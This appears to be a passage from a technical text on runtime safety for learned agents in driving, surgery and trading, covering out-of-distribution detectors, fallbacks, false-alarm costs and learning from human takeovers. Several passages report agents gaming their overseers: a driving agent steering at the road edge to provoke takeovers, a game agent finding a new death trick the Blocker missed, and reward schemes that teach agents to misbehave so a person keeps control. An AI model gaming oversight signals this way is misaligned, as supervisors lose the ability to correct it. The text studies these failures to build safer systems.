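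In surgery, the right fallback can change within seconds. Before an instrument touches tissue, the robot can stop or back away. Halfway through a cut, a blade held still may cut deeper as the patient breathes, and pulling it out may open a vessel it was pressing shut. Letting go of a half-closed clip can start bleeding, while holding it may be safe for a minute. The team therefore has to write a separate fallback for each stage of the task and test it on moving, bleeding tissue. If a stage has no safe automatic fallback, the agent should not begin it until a surgeon has hands on the controls.

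## Recognizing unfamiliar situations

A safety filter predicts the result of each action with a model, and the model may be wrong in situations that its designers never considered. *Out-of-distribution detection* tries to recognize such situations by measuring how much the agent's current input differs from its training data. If the difference is too large, the system switches from the policy to a *fallback*, a simpler behavior such as driving more slowly or closing a position.

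Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on an agent that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. When network conditions matched its training, the agent beat a simple rule. In other conditions it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing at random. Rotman and colleagues built three versions that switched to the rule after an alarm. Across 30 mismatched conditions, all three had better average and worst-case results than the agent alone. False alarms made them somewhat worse than the agent in familiar conditions, though still better than the rule.

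### What a detector can measure

*Ensemble disagreement* compares several networks that learned from the same data but started from different random values. They tend to agree where data were plentiful and to diverge elsewhere. If $M$ networks each predict the next state, $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$, and $\bar s_{t+1}$ is their average, the score is

$$z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl\|\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\bigr\|^2$$

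Engineers can train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. They can compare the networks' actions or their estimates of future reward. Comparing actions worked worst for Rotman and colleagues, probably because several different actions can be equally good, so the networks disagreed even in familiar conditions. Dropout, a version that takes less computation, switches off random parts of a single network and repeats the calculation several times. Checking for disagreement doesn't reveal errors that the networks share. For example, several networks that learned braking distances only up to 25 meters per second may all predict nearly the same straight-line increase at higher speeds.

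*Reconstruction error* comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar inputs usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared difference $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ between the input and the copy serves as the score. But a powerful autoencoder may copy a snow-covered road well even if its training data contained no snow. A small object that matters greatly to a driver may also change too few pixels to raise the error much.

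*Distance from training data* needs no network. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input $x$ lies from the training average $\mu$, allowing through the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for how much the inputs normally vary and move together:

$$z_t=(x_t-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x_t-\mu)$$

Mahalanobis distance scores how unusual a situation is by measuring how far it lies from the average of the training data, taking into account how the variables vary together. A speed of 25 meters per second and a gap of ten meters to the car ahead may each be common in the training data, but the combination is rare and gets a high score. The formula treats the training data as one oval cloud, so it can miss unfamiliar situations near the center. If an agent trained only in very calm and very turbulent markets, a market halfway between them gets the lowest score, although the agent never saw one. Density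 estimates, which measure how much training data lies nearby, can handle separate clouds but become unreliable when there are many input variables.

*Prediction error over time* compares what happened with what a learned model predicted from the previous state and action. Small errors can add up to strong evidence. With $e_t$ for the latest error, $\nu$ for its usual size and $k$ for a small allowance, a running total is

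$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

If the usual error is 1.0 and the allowance is 0.2, an error of 1.5 caused by worn brakes adds 0.3 to the total at each step. The total then reaches an alarm threshold of 3 after ten steps. This method checks the dynamics directly, but only those the agent has triggered. For example, a car that has not braked since it reached the ice has no braking error to measure. None of the four methods detects a change in reward alone, such as a higher exchange fee that is not among the inputs.

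### Familiar inputs with changed dynamics

The first three methods do not take into account the effects of an action. If a road looks normal but has half its usual grip, their scores stay low until the car slides into a position that looks unfamiliar.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured how much harder such changes are to detect. It tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, with nine kinds of fault introduced partway through the flight. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a faulty moment a higher score than a fault-free one from the same point in a flight, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for five of the faults. The last column gives the share of fault-free moments that would set off an alarm if the threshold were set to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

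| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Statistics over a time window | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all observations | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Every movement about 2.2 times as large | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% |
| Observations that arrive late | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% |

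Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a real earlier reading and looks normal. Mild changes are also hard to detect. When every movement was only 15% larger, the AUROC for prediction error fell from 0.927 to 0.608. These results come from one policy in one simple simulator, so detectors may rank differently elsewhere.

A supplier's AUROC can also be misleading. One detector in the benchmark had an AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared moments after the fault with moments before it. But the detector's score tended to rise late in every flight, faulty or not, and its AUROC fell to 0.539 when they compared moments at equal times in flight.

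A simple detector can outperform more complicated ones. The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only the average of each episode's data and its similarity to a summary of the training data. It was on average about five percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives and used about 1/600 of the computation.

### A trading agent that can decline to trade

In *FineFT*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a detector into an agent that trades cryptocurrency futures. The agent trades with fivefold leverage, so a 2% price move changes its capital by 10%.

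Qin and colleagues trained seven networks to estimate Q-values from 2022 price data. Each piece of experience mainly updated the network whose estimate for it was already most accurate, so the networks specialized. The researchers then divided the first five months of 2023 into five types of market, from falling to rising, and kept the most profitable network for each type. They also trained a variational autoencoder, which measures reconstruction error in terms of probability, on the market indicators from each type.

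Every five minutes, each autoencoder computes a loss $L^i(y_t)$ for the current indicators $y_t$, which is high if they fit market type $i$ badly. The familiarity score is the share of reference data $Y_i$ from that type with at least as high a loss:

$$R^i_t=\frac{\text{number of } y \in Y_i \text{ with } L^i(y)\ge L^i(y_t)}{\text{number of } y \in Y_i}$$

The system averages this score over the last 60 to 240 steps, depending on the market, with more weight on recent ones. If the highest of the five averages exceeds a threshold, the network for that type trades. Otherwise a conservative policy takes over. It never opens a position, and it closes the current one only if that trade's drawdown (its fall from its highest value) exceeds 5%.

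Qin and colleagues compared FineFT with 12 other methods in four markets from June to December 2023. For each market, the table shows FineFT and whichever of the other 12 had the highest return.

| Market | FineFT return | Best rival's return | FineFT maximum drawdown | That rival's maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 86.7% | 15.5% | 34.9% |
| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 33.4% | 23.5% | 42.6% |
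| Polkadot | 18.4% | 220.4% | 21.9% | 32.4% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 48.7% | 17.0% | 48.3% |

FineFT had the smaller drawdown in every row but the higher return only for Bitcoin. According to the paper's text, it had the lowest risk in all four markets and the highest profit in two, but the paper's results contradict this. Another method, RAQR, had drawdowns of only 4.7% for Polkadot and 6.1% for Ether, though it lost money on both.

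Part of FineFT's low risk comes from trading little. In the Polkadot test, it changed its position only twice in seven months. The threshold was 0.76, but data exactly like the reference set would average only 0.5 on the score for their own type. To pass it, the market had to look more typical than most of the data the autoencoder learned from. In the Bitcoin test, the conservative policy was in control most of the time, and more often as the training data grew older.

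The detector probably helps beyond this, because a version without the threshold did worse. In unfamiliar markets all five scores were similarly low, so the version without it kept switching between networks and paying to rebuild its position. But each result comes from a single training run, and no test compared FineFT with an agent that stopped trading just as often but at random times.

FineFT can also miss a change in market dynamics, because its autoencoders examine only the market indicators. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern of indicators before prices fell in mid-October and before they rose a few weeks later. The autoencoders would treat the two periods as equally familiar.

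### How far to trust a surgical plan

Some robot policies plan a series of movements from one set of camera images, then carry out a fixed number of them before using new images. If the tissue slips in the meantime, the robot continues with an outdated plan. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) shorten the plan when it appears unstable. They trained their policy by imitation, but the method could work for any policy that turns random noise into a plan.

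The system generates two plans from the same images, starting from almost identical noise. At each future step $i$ it measures how far apart the planned actions are:

$$\delta_i=\bigl\|A_i^{(1)}-A_i^{(2)}\bigr\|$$

The robot follows the first plan until $\delta_i$ exceeds a fixed limit or jumps sharply from one step to the next. It then takes new images and plans again. A minimum length prevents it from replanning constantly.

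On a real two-armed robot with artificial tissue, the method raised the success rate from 55% to 80% for lifting and cutting out a marked spot, and from 55% to 60% for passing a needle between the arms. Each result comes from only 20 trials, so even the larger gain could be due to chance. A fixed but shorter plan may also provide much of the benefit. In a separate comparison with ten trials each, cutting succeeded in 40% of trials with the longest plan, 60% with the best fixed length and 70% with the adaptive length, a difference of one trial between the last two.

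The two plans share one network, so they can match and both be wrong. The method also has no rule for stopping, so if every new plan is unstable, the robot continues in short steps when it should probably stop and alert the surgeon.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that checks whether a robot's successive plans agree. A stalled robot may still produce consistent plans, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing.

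### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one road segment in 10,000 is both hazardous and unfamiliar. A detector raises an alarm on 95% of these segments and on 1% of all others. A million segments include 100 hazardous ones, which cause 95 alarms, and 999,900 others, which cause 9,999. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$\Pr(\text{hazard}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%$$

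If each segment is a kilometer long and a robotaxi drives 300 km a day, it will have about three false alarms a day and one genuine alarm every five weeks. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The 95% detection rate would also be hard to check, because the team would have to drive about a million kilometers to meet 100 real hazards.

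False alarms are also a problem for driving policies, where the event to be detected is less rare. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, used dropout to measure uncertainty in simulated traffic. The most uncertain tenth of cases ended in a collision, off the road or short of the destination 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain tenth. In the main test, at most 3.6% of all simulated drivers failed in one of these ways. If the most uncertain tenth triggered alarms, at least 64% of those alarms would therefore be false, even if every failure fell in that tenth. Marvi and colleagues use the uncertainty signal in training, where half the simulated drivers earn extra reward for making their neighbors more uncertain.

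Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on the fallback. Let $p$ be the share of situations that are hazardous, $d$ the share of hazards the detector catches, $S$ the loss that the fallback prevents each time and $C$ the cost of a false alarm. The detector breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

$$f^{*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{C}$$

In the road example, the detector raises 105 false alarms for every hazard it catches, so the fallback is worthwhile only if $S$ is more than 105 times $C$. A fallback with a small $C$ makes this condition much easier to meet, so the detector can be more sensitive.

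*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a more detailed version of this formula for simulated robot arms, with a fallback that stops the arm and restarts the task. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would help only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. A real monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate did worse than no monitor. In these tests a failure only wasted time. If failures injured people, $S$ would be far larger, and so would the acceptable false-alarm rate.

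That result shows the risk of copying a threshold from another project. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also sets its threshold at 5% false alarms on successful runs. *FailureSpot* (2026) varies the threshold over the course of a task, since some stages normally produce higher scores than others. For a power grid method in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), the designers instead decide what share of known critical states the detector may miss, and the system hands the states it flags to a conventional controller. Limiting missed detections suits dangerous tasks better, provided that the task can tolerate switching to the fallback on the resulting false alarms.

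### Choosing a fallback

A car that slows from 25 to 20 meters per second needs 36% less distance to brake and loses ten seconds per kilometer. If there are 105 false alarms for each hazard caught, slowing for one kilometer at each false alarm adds about 18 minutes of delay. Pulling over for five minutes each time adds almost nine hours. If another vehicle hits the stopped car once in every 10,000 stops, those 105 stops also carry about a 1% risk of a crash. Pulling over therefore does more harm than good unless the hazard would cause a crash more than 1% of the time.

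The car can slow down at the first alarm and pull over only if a second check confirms the alarm. Suppose each check detects 95% of unfamiliar situations and raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar ones, and that their errors are independent. If the first check raises 95 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones, the second confirms about 90 of the genuine alarms and 100 of the false ones, so 47% of the alarms that pass both checks are genuine. Two networks that analyze the same image will share many errors, so a measurement of tire slip is a better second check on a camera-based alarm.

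A trading agent can stop opening positions, which has no direct cost, or reduce the ones it holds. If it sells half of a $10 million position and buys it back after a false alarm, losing 0.05% on each trade, the false alarm costs $5,000. If the alarm is genuine and the price then falls 10%, selling half saves $500,000. Selling half at every alarm is therefore profitable if more than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Missed profits can be larger than trading costs, as FineFT's Polkadot result shows.

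If a surgical robot holds still for five seconds at each alarm, twenty false alarms would add less than two minutes to an operation. Handing over to the surgeon takes longer and interrupts other work, so where holding still is safe, the robot could do that first and hand over if the alarm continues. Halfway through a cut, when holding still is unsafe, the robot should hand over at once.

### Switching too late and switching back and forth

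A detector can rank situations well and still raise its alarm too late. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, the best detector of enlarged movements took an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score it had produced on fault-free validation data. A detector with a slightly lower AUROC needed only 27 steps. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) therefore treats the choice of threshold as a trade-off between the false-alarm rate and the average time to detect a failure.

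Averaging also delays detection. Suppose FineFT's Bitcoin score has been steady at 0.8 when the market becomes completely unfamiliar and every new score is zero. With the paper's weights, rescaled to add up to one, the average takes about an hour and a half to fall below the threshold of 0.5. A 4% price move against a fully leveraged position in that time would cost a fifth of the capital.

An early alarm is useless if the fallback can't prevent the failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted 66 failed runs of one robot policy from many earlier moments. Only 14 runs had a moment from which the policy had at least an even chance of succeeding on its own. Adding a simple scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses and backs away, raised the number to 34. The same script made recovery less likely in other tests, so a team has to test the fallback as thoroughly as the detector.

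Reacting faster can cause needless switching, because a score near the threshold can cross it repeatedly. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (Asadi and Safabakhsh, 2026) describes this problem in systems that choose among several trading policies, where a slow classifier keeps the wrong policy after the market changes and a fast one switches unnecessarily. The paper's system searches for similar past markets and uses a language model to choose a policy that did well in them. With fivefold leverage and FineFT's fee of 0.02%, reversing a full position costs 0.2% of the agent's capital, so ten needless reversals cost 2%.

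The usual remedy for false alarms is to require several alarms in a row. Rotman and colleagues' novelty detector waited for three. At ten checks a second, waiting for three alarms delays a car's response by 0.2 seconds, or five meters at freeway speed, but for an agent that checks every five minutes the delay is ten minutes. Two thresholds can also help. For example, a car might slow down when its novelty score rises above 0.8 and return to normal only after the score has stayed below 0.5 for ten seconds. Some systems adjust gradually instead of switching abruptly. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), disagreement among several critics continuously adjusts how far a driving controller may relax its constraints.

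A low unfamiliarity score does not always justify returning control to the policy. A car that has pulled over is on the shoulder beside fast traffic, and if the policy was never trained to start from there, the fallback has put it in another unfamiliar situation. The team should train the policy to start from wherever each fallback can end, or leave the restart to a person.

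## Using human corrections while the agent learns

A fallback gets the agent out of danger, but the agent usually learns nothing from it. When a person takes over instead, the agent can also learn from the correction if the system records it and trains the agent on it. Such an *intervention* can make early training much safer, but only to the extent that the person notices danger in time and responds well.

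### Showing, blocking and taking over

The simplest way to learn from a person is imitation learning. The system records each observation $o$ and the action $a_h$ the person chose, then trains the policy $\pi$ to make those actions more likely, usually by minimizing the average of $-\log\pi(a_h\mid o)$. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, recorded about an hour of human driving in a simulator. The human reached the destination in 98% of trips, but a network trained to imitate the recording did so in only 1% of trips in new scenes.

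A person can instead let the agent act and block only the dangerous actions. For each decision, the system records the situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. When the person blocks an action, the system sends a safe one to the machine and gives the agent a penalty in place of the reward, which makes the agent less likely to propose the dangerous action again. A second network can learn from these records to do the blocking.

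In a takeover, the person controls the machine for a few seconds and then hands it back. At each moment, the system records the action the agent proposed, the action the person took and what happened next. The algorithm can then raise the value of the person's action and lower the value of the agent's. Some methods use only the timing of the takeover. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a takeover begins and doesn't assume that the person's actions are close to the best possible.

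### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents in three Atari games without a single catastrophe. They counted one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. A network called the Blocker learned to imitate those decisions and then took over for the rest of training.

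Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. Agents that received large penalties but were not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%, so the Blocker had to stay on permanently.

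The Blocker failed in Road Runner, where a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level and scores more there than on the harder second level. An early Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because that position looks unlike the rest of the game. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, after which deaths fell from 2 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000. Byrd's spoofing detector can also miss behavior that looks unlike the rest of its training data.

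Saunders and colleagues also estimated how long a human would have to watch:

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs per decision, $\rho$ is the number of decisions per attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 is about four hours. As the agent becomes safer, a person has to watch longer to collect each new example. An agent that had already learned to avoid the bottom of the screen would attempt a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 decisions, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

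### How a takeover lowers the value of an action

Li, Peng and Zhou's method, HACO, brought human takeovers to reinforcement learning for driving. A person supervises a simulated car and can take over with a steering wheel and pedals. The agent receives no reward for progress or safety. It learns its value estimates from the takeovers, treating the person's actions as good. The agent can therefore get more actions counted as good by provoking takeovers. In one version, it drove straight at the edge of the road to make the person take control.

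HACO closes the loophole with a cost at the first moment of each takeover:

$$c=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}$$

Here $a_n$ is the agent's action and $a_h$ is the person's, each a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the two point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. When Li and colleagues instead used a flat cost of 1 per takeover, the agent learned not to move. They attribute this to late takeovers, which can penalize the agent for an action that was already correcting its mistake.

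Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe a simpler successor, PVP, which they first presented in 2023. It works like this:

1. The agent observes the state $s$ and proposes an action $a_n$.
2. The person either lets it pass or takes over and carries out $a_h$.
3. The system records $s$, the proposed action, any human action and the next state $s'$. Takeovers go into one collection and everything else into another.
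4. The algorithm draws equal numbers of records from the two collections, so that the agent's own driving doesn't swamp the rare takeovers.
5. For each takeover record, it moves the value of the person's action toward +1 and the value of the replaced action toward −1.
6. For every record, it moves the value of the action that was really carried out toward the discounted value of the best next action, with no reward added.
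7. It adjusts the policy to choose actions with higher values.

Steps 5 and 6 together minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\bigl[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2+(Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'))^2\bigr]$$

Suppose the agent is about to hold its speed and the person brakes instead. The agent's values are 0.4 for holding speed and 0.1 for braking, and the correction labels them -1 and 1. If each update moves each value a tenth of the way to its label, holding speed falls to 0.26 and braking rises to 0.19 after one update. After two, the values are 0.13 and 0.27, so braking has the higher value.

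The second term spreads these values to moments when nobody intervened. With $\gamma=0.99$, an action's value moves toward 0.99 if the action leads in one step to a state whose best action is worth 1, and toward 0.90 if that state is ten steps away. When Peng and colleagues removed this term, the share of successful trips in simulation fell from 86% to 22%.

Rewarding the person's actions with +1 and the agent's replaced actions with −1 teaches the agent to misbehave so that the person keeps driving. The replaced action never happened, so there is no next state from which to calculate its value, and only the +1 can enter the calculation.

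### From simulators to real machines

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. Their method, H-DSAC, extends PVP by predicting a range of values for each action instead of a single number. The vehicle started with a random policy and a driver ready to take over. Takeovers became less frequent, rose sharply when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles appeared about halfway through, and then fell again. After 80,000 decisions the vehicle completed the route without help, and it later drove a second route it had not trained on. At ten decisions per second, the full run of 100,000 would take almost three hours, although the paper reports about two.

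*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) adds a term to PVP that also trains the policy to imitate the person's actions. The resulting method, PVP4Real, taught a delivery robot to cross a corridor using camera images. In 20 trials of each task, the robot succeeded in 90% of encounters with a walking person and 100% of emergency stops, compared with 45% and 60% for a policy trained only by imitation on a similar amount of human control. The method also taught a four-legged robot to follow a person.

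Lin and colleagues reduced the human's role much further when training a robot arm. In UniIntervene++, a second learner decides whether the arm follows the policy, returns to a previously successful path, or runs a program written for the task. People controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on an operator for corrections. Average success over five tasks was 90%, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL. But the automated helpers controlled more than half of the training steps, and without the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks where the team tested this. Someone also had to watch the arm in case it did something dangerous, and the 0.77% does not include that time.

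| Method | Machine | Training | Human part | Training crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | Simulated car | 50 minutes | 28% of steps | 30 |
| PVP | Simulated car | About an hour | 37% of steps | 77 |
| H-DSAC | Simulated car | 50,000 steps | 30% of steps | 32 |
| H-DSAC | Real vehicle | Two to three hours | Takeovers when needed | Not given |
| PVP4Real | Two mobile robots | 15 minutes per task | About 7 minutes of supervision | Not given |
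| UniIntervene++ | Robot arm | 29 to 131 minutes per task | 0.77% of steps | Not given |

The simulated results are a large improvement on learning without human supervision. The best conventional agent in the HACO experiments succeeded about as often in testing, but crashed about 2,768 times in training. The HACO agent's 30 crashes in 50 minutes still amount to one every 100 seconds, even with a person's hands on the wheel. A real road might be easier, because the simulated ones were full of obstacles, but nobody could accept a crash rate close to that on a real road. The missing crash counts for the real machines are therefore a serious gap.

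The rankings are also unreliable. HACO succeeded on 83% of test trips in its own paper but 14% in the PVP paper, where a person supervised it with a keyboard in a single run. PVP had 77 training crashes in its own paper and 34 in the H-DSAC paper. The person supervising and the control device may affect the results more than the choice between these algorithms.

### Why surgery and trading are harder

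At a 2023 symposium, Mahdi Tavakoli's group presented an early surgical example in which a person supervised the robot live and gave demonstrations while it learned. A surgeon can correct an agent this way while it trains on silicone or animal tissue, but training it on a patient from random behavior would be unacceptable. Surgeons can correct only the errors they notice, and they may not notice excessive force.

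Training with a simulated partner can spare the surgeon's time. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) trained policies that share control of a simulated instrument with a human. In some runs the training partner was another learning agent, and in others it was a fixed formula that pulled the instrument along its path like a spring. Two real operators then worked with the finished policies. The policies trained with the formula were faster and succeeded in every recorded trial, while those trained with a learning partner pushed against the operators more. The learning partner had probably learned to act in ways that real people don't, as can happen with self-play in driving. The policies did not learn from the operators, and the task involved a rigid obstacle rather than tissue, so this is weak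 evidence about live correction in surgery.

Corrections are rarer in trading because a person often can't tell whether the agent was wrong. Suppose a trader's corrections improve the price of an order by 0.01% on average, while chance moves each price by about 0.2% in either direction. It would take about 3,200 corrected orders and as many uncorrected ones to be reasonably sure that the corrections help. Because chance can make a good correction lose money or a bad one profit, the trader may learn the wrong lesson and pass it on to the agent. Many agents also trade too fast for a person to correct them. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least a tenth of a second per decision, and a market maker may update its quotes many times in that period.

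Blocking an agent's bad actions suits trading better than demonstrating good ones. A compliance officer can recognize a sequence of orders as spoofing without knowing what the most profitable legal trade would have been. Reviewers can label such sequences after the market closes, when speed doesn't matter.

### Late, tired and inconsistent supervisors

At 15 meters per second, a driver who takes over 1.5 seconds late lets the car travel another 22.5 meters. PVP lowers the value of only the actions the driver replaced. The agent's actions during the delay lead to a state in which a good correction exists, so once the agent has learned that correction, the second term of the formula gives those earlier actions high values. The agent can therefore learn to brake hard and late, as the driver did.

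Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, measured how much such imperfect corrections matter. They collected 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, some of them too late or unnecessary. Their method creates alternatives to the recorded driving by shifting each driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the car's own plans. It then trains a network to score them all. The car's driving model learns from the best alternative if it scores clearly higher than the recorded driving, which happened for about a third of the moments just before a takeover.

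The original model succeeded in 70.9% of 587 reconstructed scenes. Copying the drivers raised this to 75.3%, and the improved corrections raised it to 81.6%. When other cars cut in, copying lowered success from 86.9% to 84.9%, while the full method raised it to 92.7%. The driving model learned by imitation rather than reward, and the other cars in the test replayed recordings, so the gain on real roads could be smaller. The result still suggests that teams should not assume that every takeover is a perfect example to copy.

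Peng and colleagues give a formula for the mistakes that remain under supervision. Let $\kappa$ be the share of all decisions in which the agent does something undesirable and the person fails to intervene. Let $\psi$ be the share of decisions the person makes, and $\varepsilon$ the share of those that are themselves undesirable. The overall rate of undesirable actions is then at most

$$\kappa+\varepsilon\psi$$

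With $\kappa=0.1\%$, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\psi=30\%$, the limit is 0.4%, or 2.4 undesirable actions a minute at ten decisions a second. These rates rise when the supervisor is tired. Each PVP experiment lasted at most an hour and was followed by at least three hours of rest. Supervisors also found it exhausting to correct agents whose actions included random variation. In the CARLA simulator, PVP succeeded on 20% of trips with this variation and 73% without it.

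The supervisor's style also affects what the agent learns. HACO's success rate fell from 83% to 40% when the person took over less often but for longer, although this was a single run. Its supervisors usually rescued the car by slowing down, and the agent became overcautious and yielded too often at intersections.

### Learning about accidents that never happen

Suppose a supervisor always takes over when the gap to the car ahead falls below 20 meters. The agent then never practices driving with a 10-meter gap. If another car cuts in that close after release, the agent must handle an unfamiliar and dangerous situation. The training data also don't record what the replaced action would have caused. PVP labels it −1 whether it would have scratched a bumper, killed a pedestrian or done no harm.

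The most direct remedy is to let the agent have the accident in a simulator. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reconstructs scenes where a human took over, so that the agent can try different actions in them. *World Engine* does something similar with failures from recorded drives. This gives the agent the missing experience, but that experience is only as realistic as the simulator's model of how other people react.

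Other methods make better use of the few dangerous moments in the records. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays takeovers and other worrying moments more often during training. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains the agent to imitate an expert's takeovers, then trains it to prefer the expert's behavior in those scenes, and repeats both steps. Each round can reveal new failures, because the updated agent gets into different situations. Neither method shows the agent what happens when nobody takes over.

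Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that seeks out catastrophes early in training, while a person is there to block them. This reduces $\rho$ in their formula, so the person collects more examples of catastrophes per hour. The method suits a game or a simulator, but on a public road, preventing each catastrophe would depend on the person reacting in time.

Lin and colleagues instead set aside periods in which the policy must work without automated help. The periods lengthen after several successes and shorten after the arm strays too far or a person has to step in. They show what the policy can do by itself, though the experiments did not measure how much these periods contributed to the result. A driving team could do the same on a test track with foam obstacles, where the supervisor can wait until the gap is ten meters or let the car hit the foam.

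## Supervising the agent in service

Once a policy is in service, the person in charge is there mainly to prevent harm, which requires a view of the problem, time to respond, and a working control. How much of each they need depends on how they divide the work with the agent.

### Four ways to divide the work

A person can approve each action in advance, share control of the machine, watch and take over when necessary, or set limits and review the results afterwards.

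| Arrangement | Driving | Surgery | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A driver confirms each lane change | A surgeon confirms each clip before the robot closes it | A trader approves each order |
| Share control | Driver and car both turn the steering wheel | A handheld cutter corrects the surgeon's hand movements | A trader sets the pace and the agent picks the prices |
| Watch and take over | A driver watches the car steer and brake | A surgeon watches a robot mill bone | A trader watches an agent sell a large block |
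| Set limits and review | A company runs driverless taxis in chosen areas | No FDA-cleared robot as of 2023 | A firm caps a market maker's position and checks its trades later |

The standard scale for driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* explains that at Levels 1 and 2, the driver stays responsible and the car helps with particular tasks. A Level 3 car does all the driving within its operating domain, but the driver has to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its domain because it must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere. The Cadillac with Momenta's R7 still needs a driver watching at all times, while Waymo classes its robotaxis as Level 4.

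Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a similar scale to 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 (86%) at Level 1, where the robot assists and the surgeon controls it continuously. Four reached Level 2, where the robot can carry out programmed actions for a particular task. Three reached Level 3, where the robot also generates a plan for the individual patient. One of these, TSolution One, mills bone for a new knee or hip while the surgeon watches. None reached Level 4 or 5. Manufacturers disclosed machine learning to the FDA for only two of the 49, so the clearances are no evidence that learned policies are safe in surgery.

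Other researchers grade the same kinds of machine differently. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at Level 4, apparently because the robot cuts by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reserves Level 4 for systems that carry out complete procedures with minimal human intervention. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) puts most commercial systems at Level 0. A hospital therefore learns more by asking what the surgeon does at each moment than by asking for the robot's level.

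### Seconds available and seconds needed

A supervisor who has to take over must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. At 20 m/s (45 mph), a car covers 50 meters during a 2.5-second takeover. If the driver then brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs another 33 meters to stop. The driver therefore needs a warning about a stationary obstacle when the car is at least 83 meters away from it.

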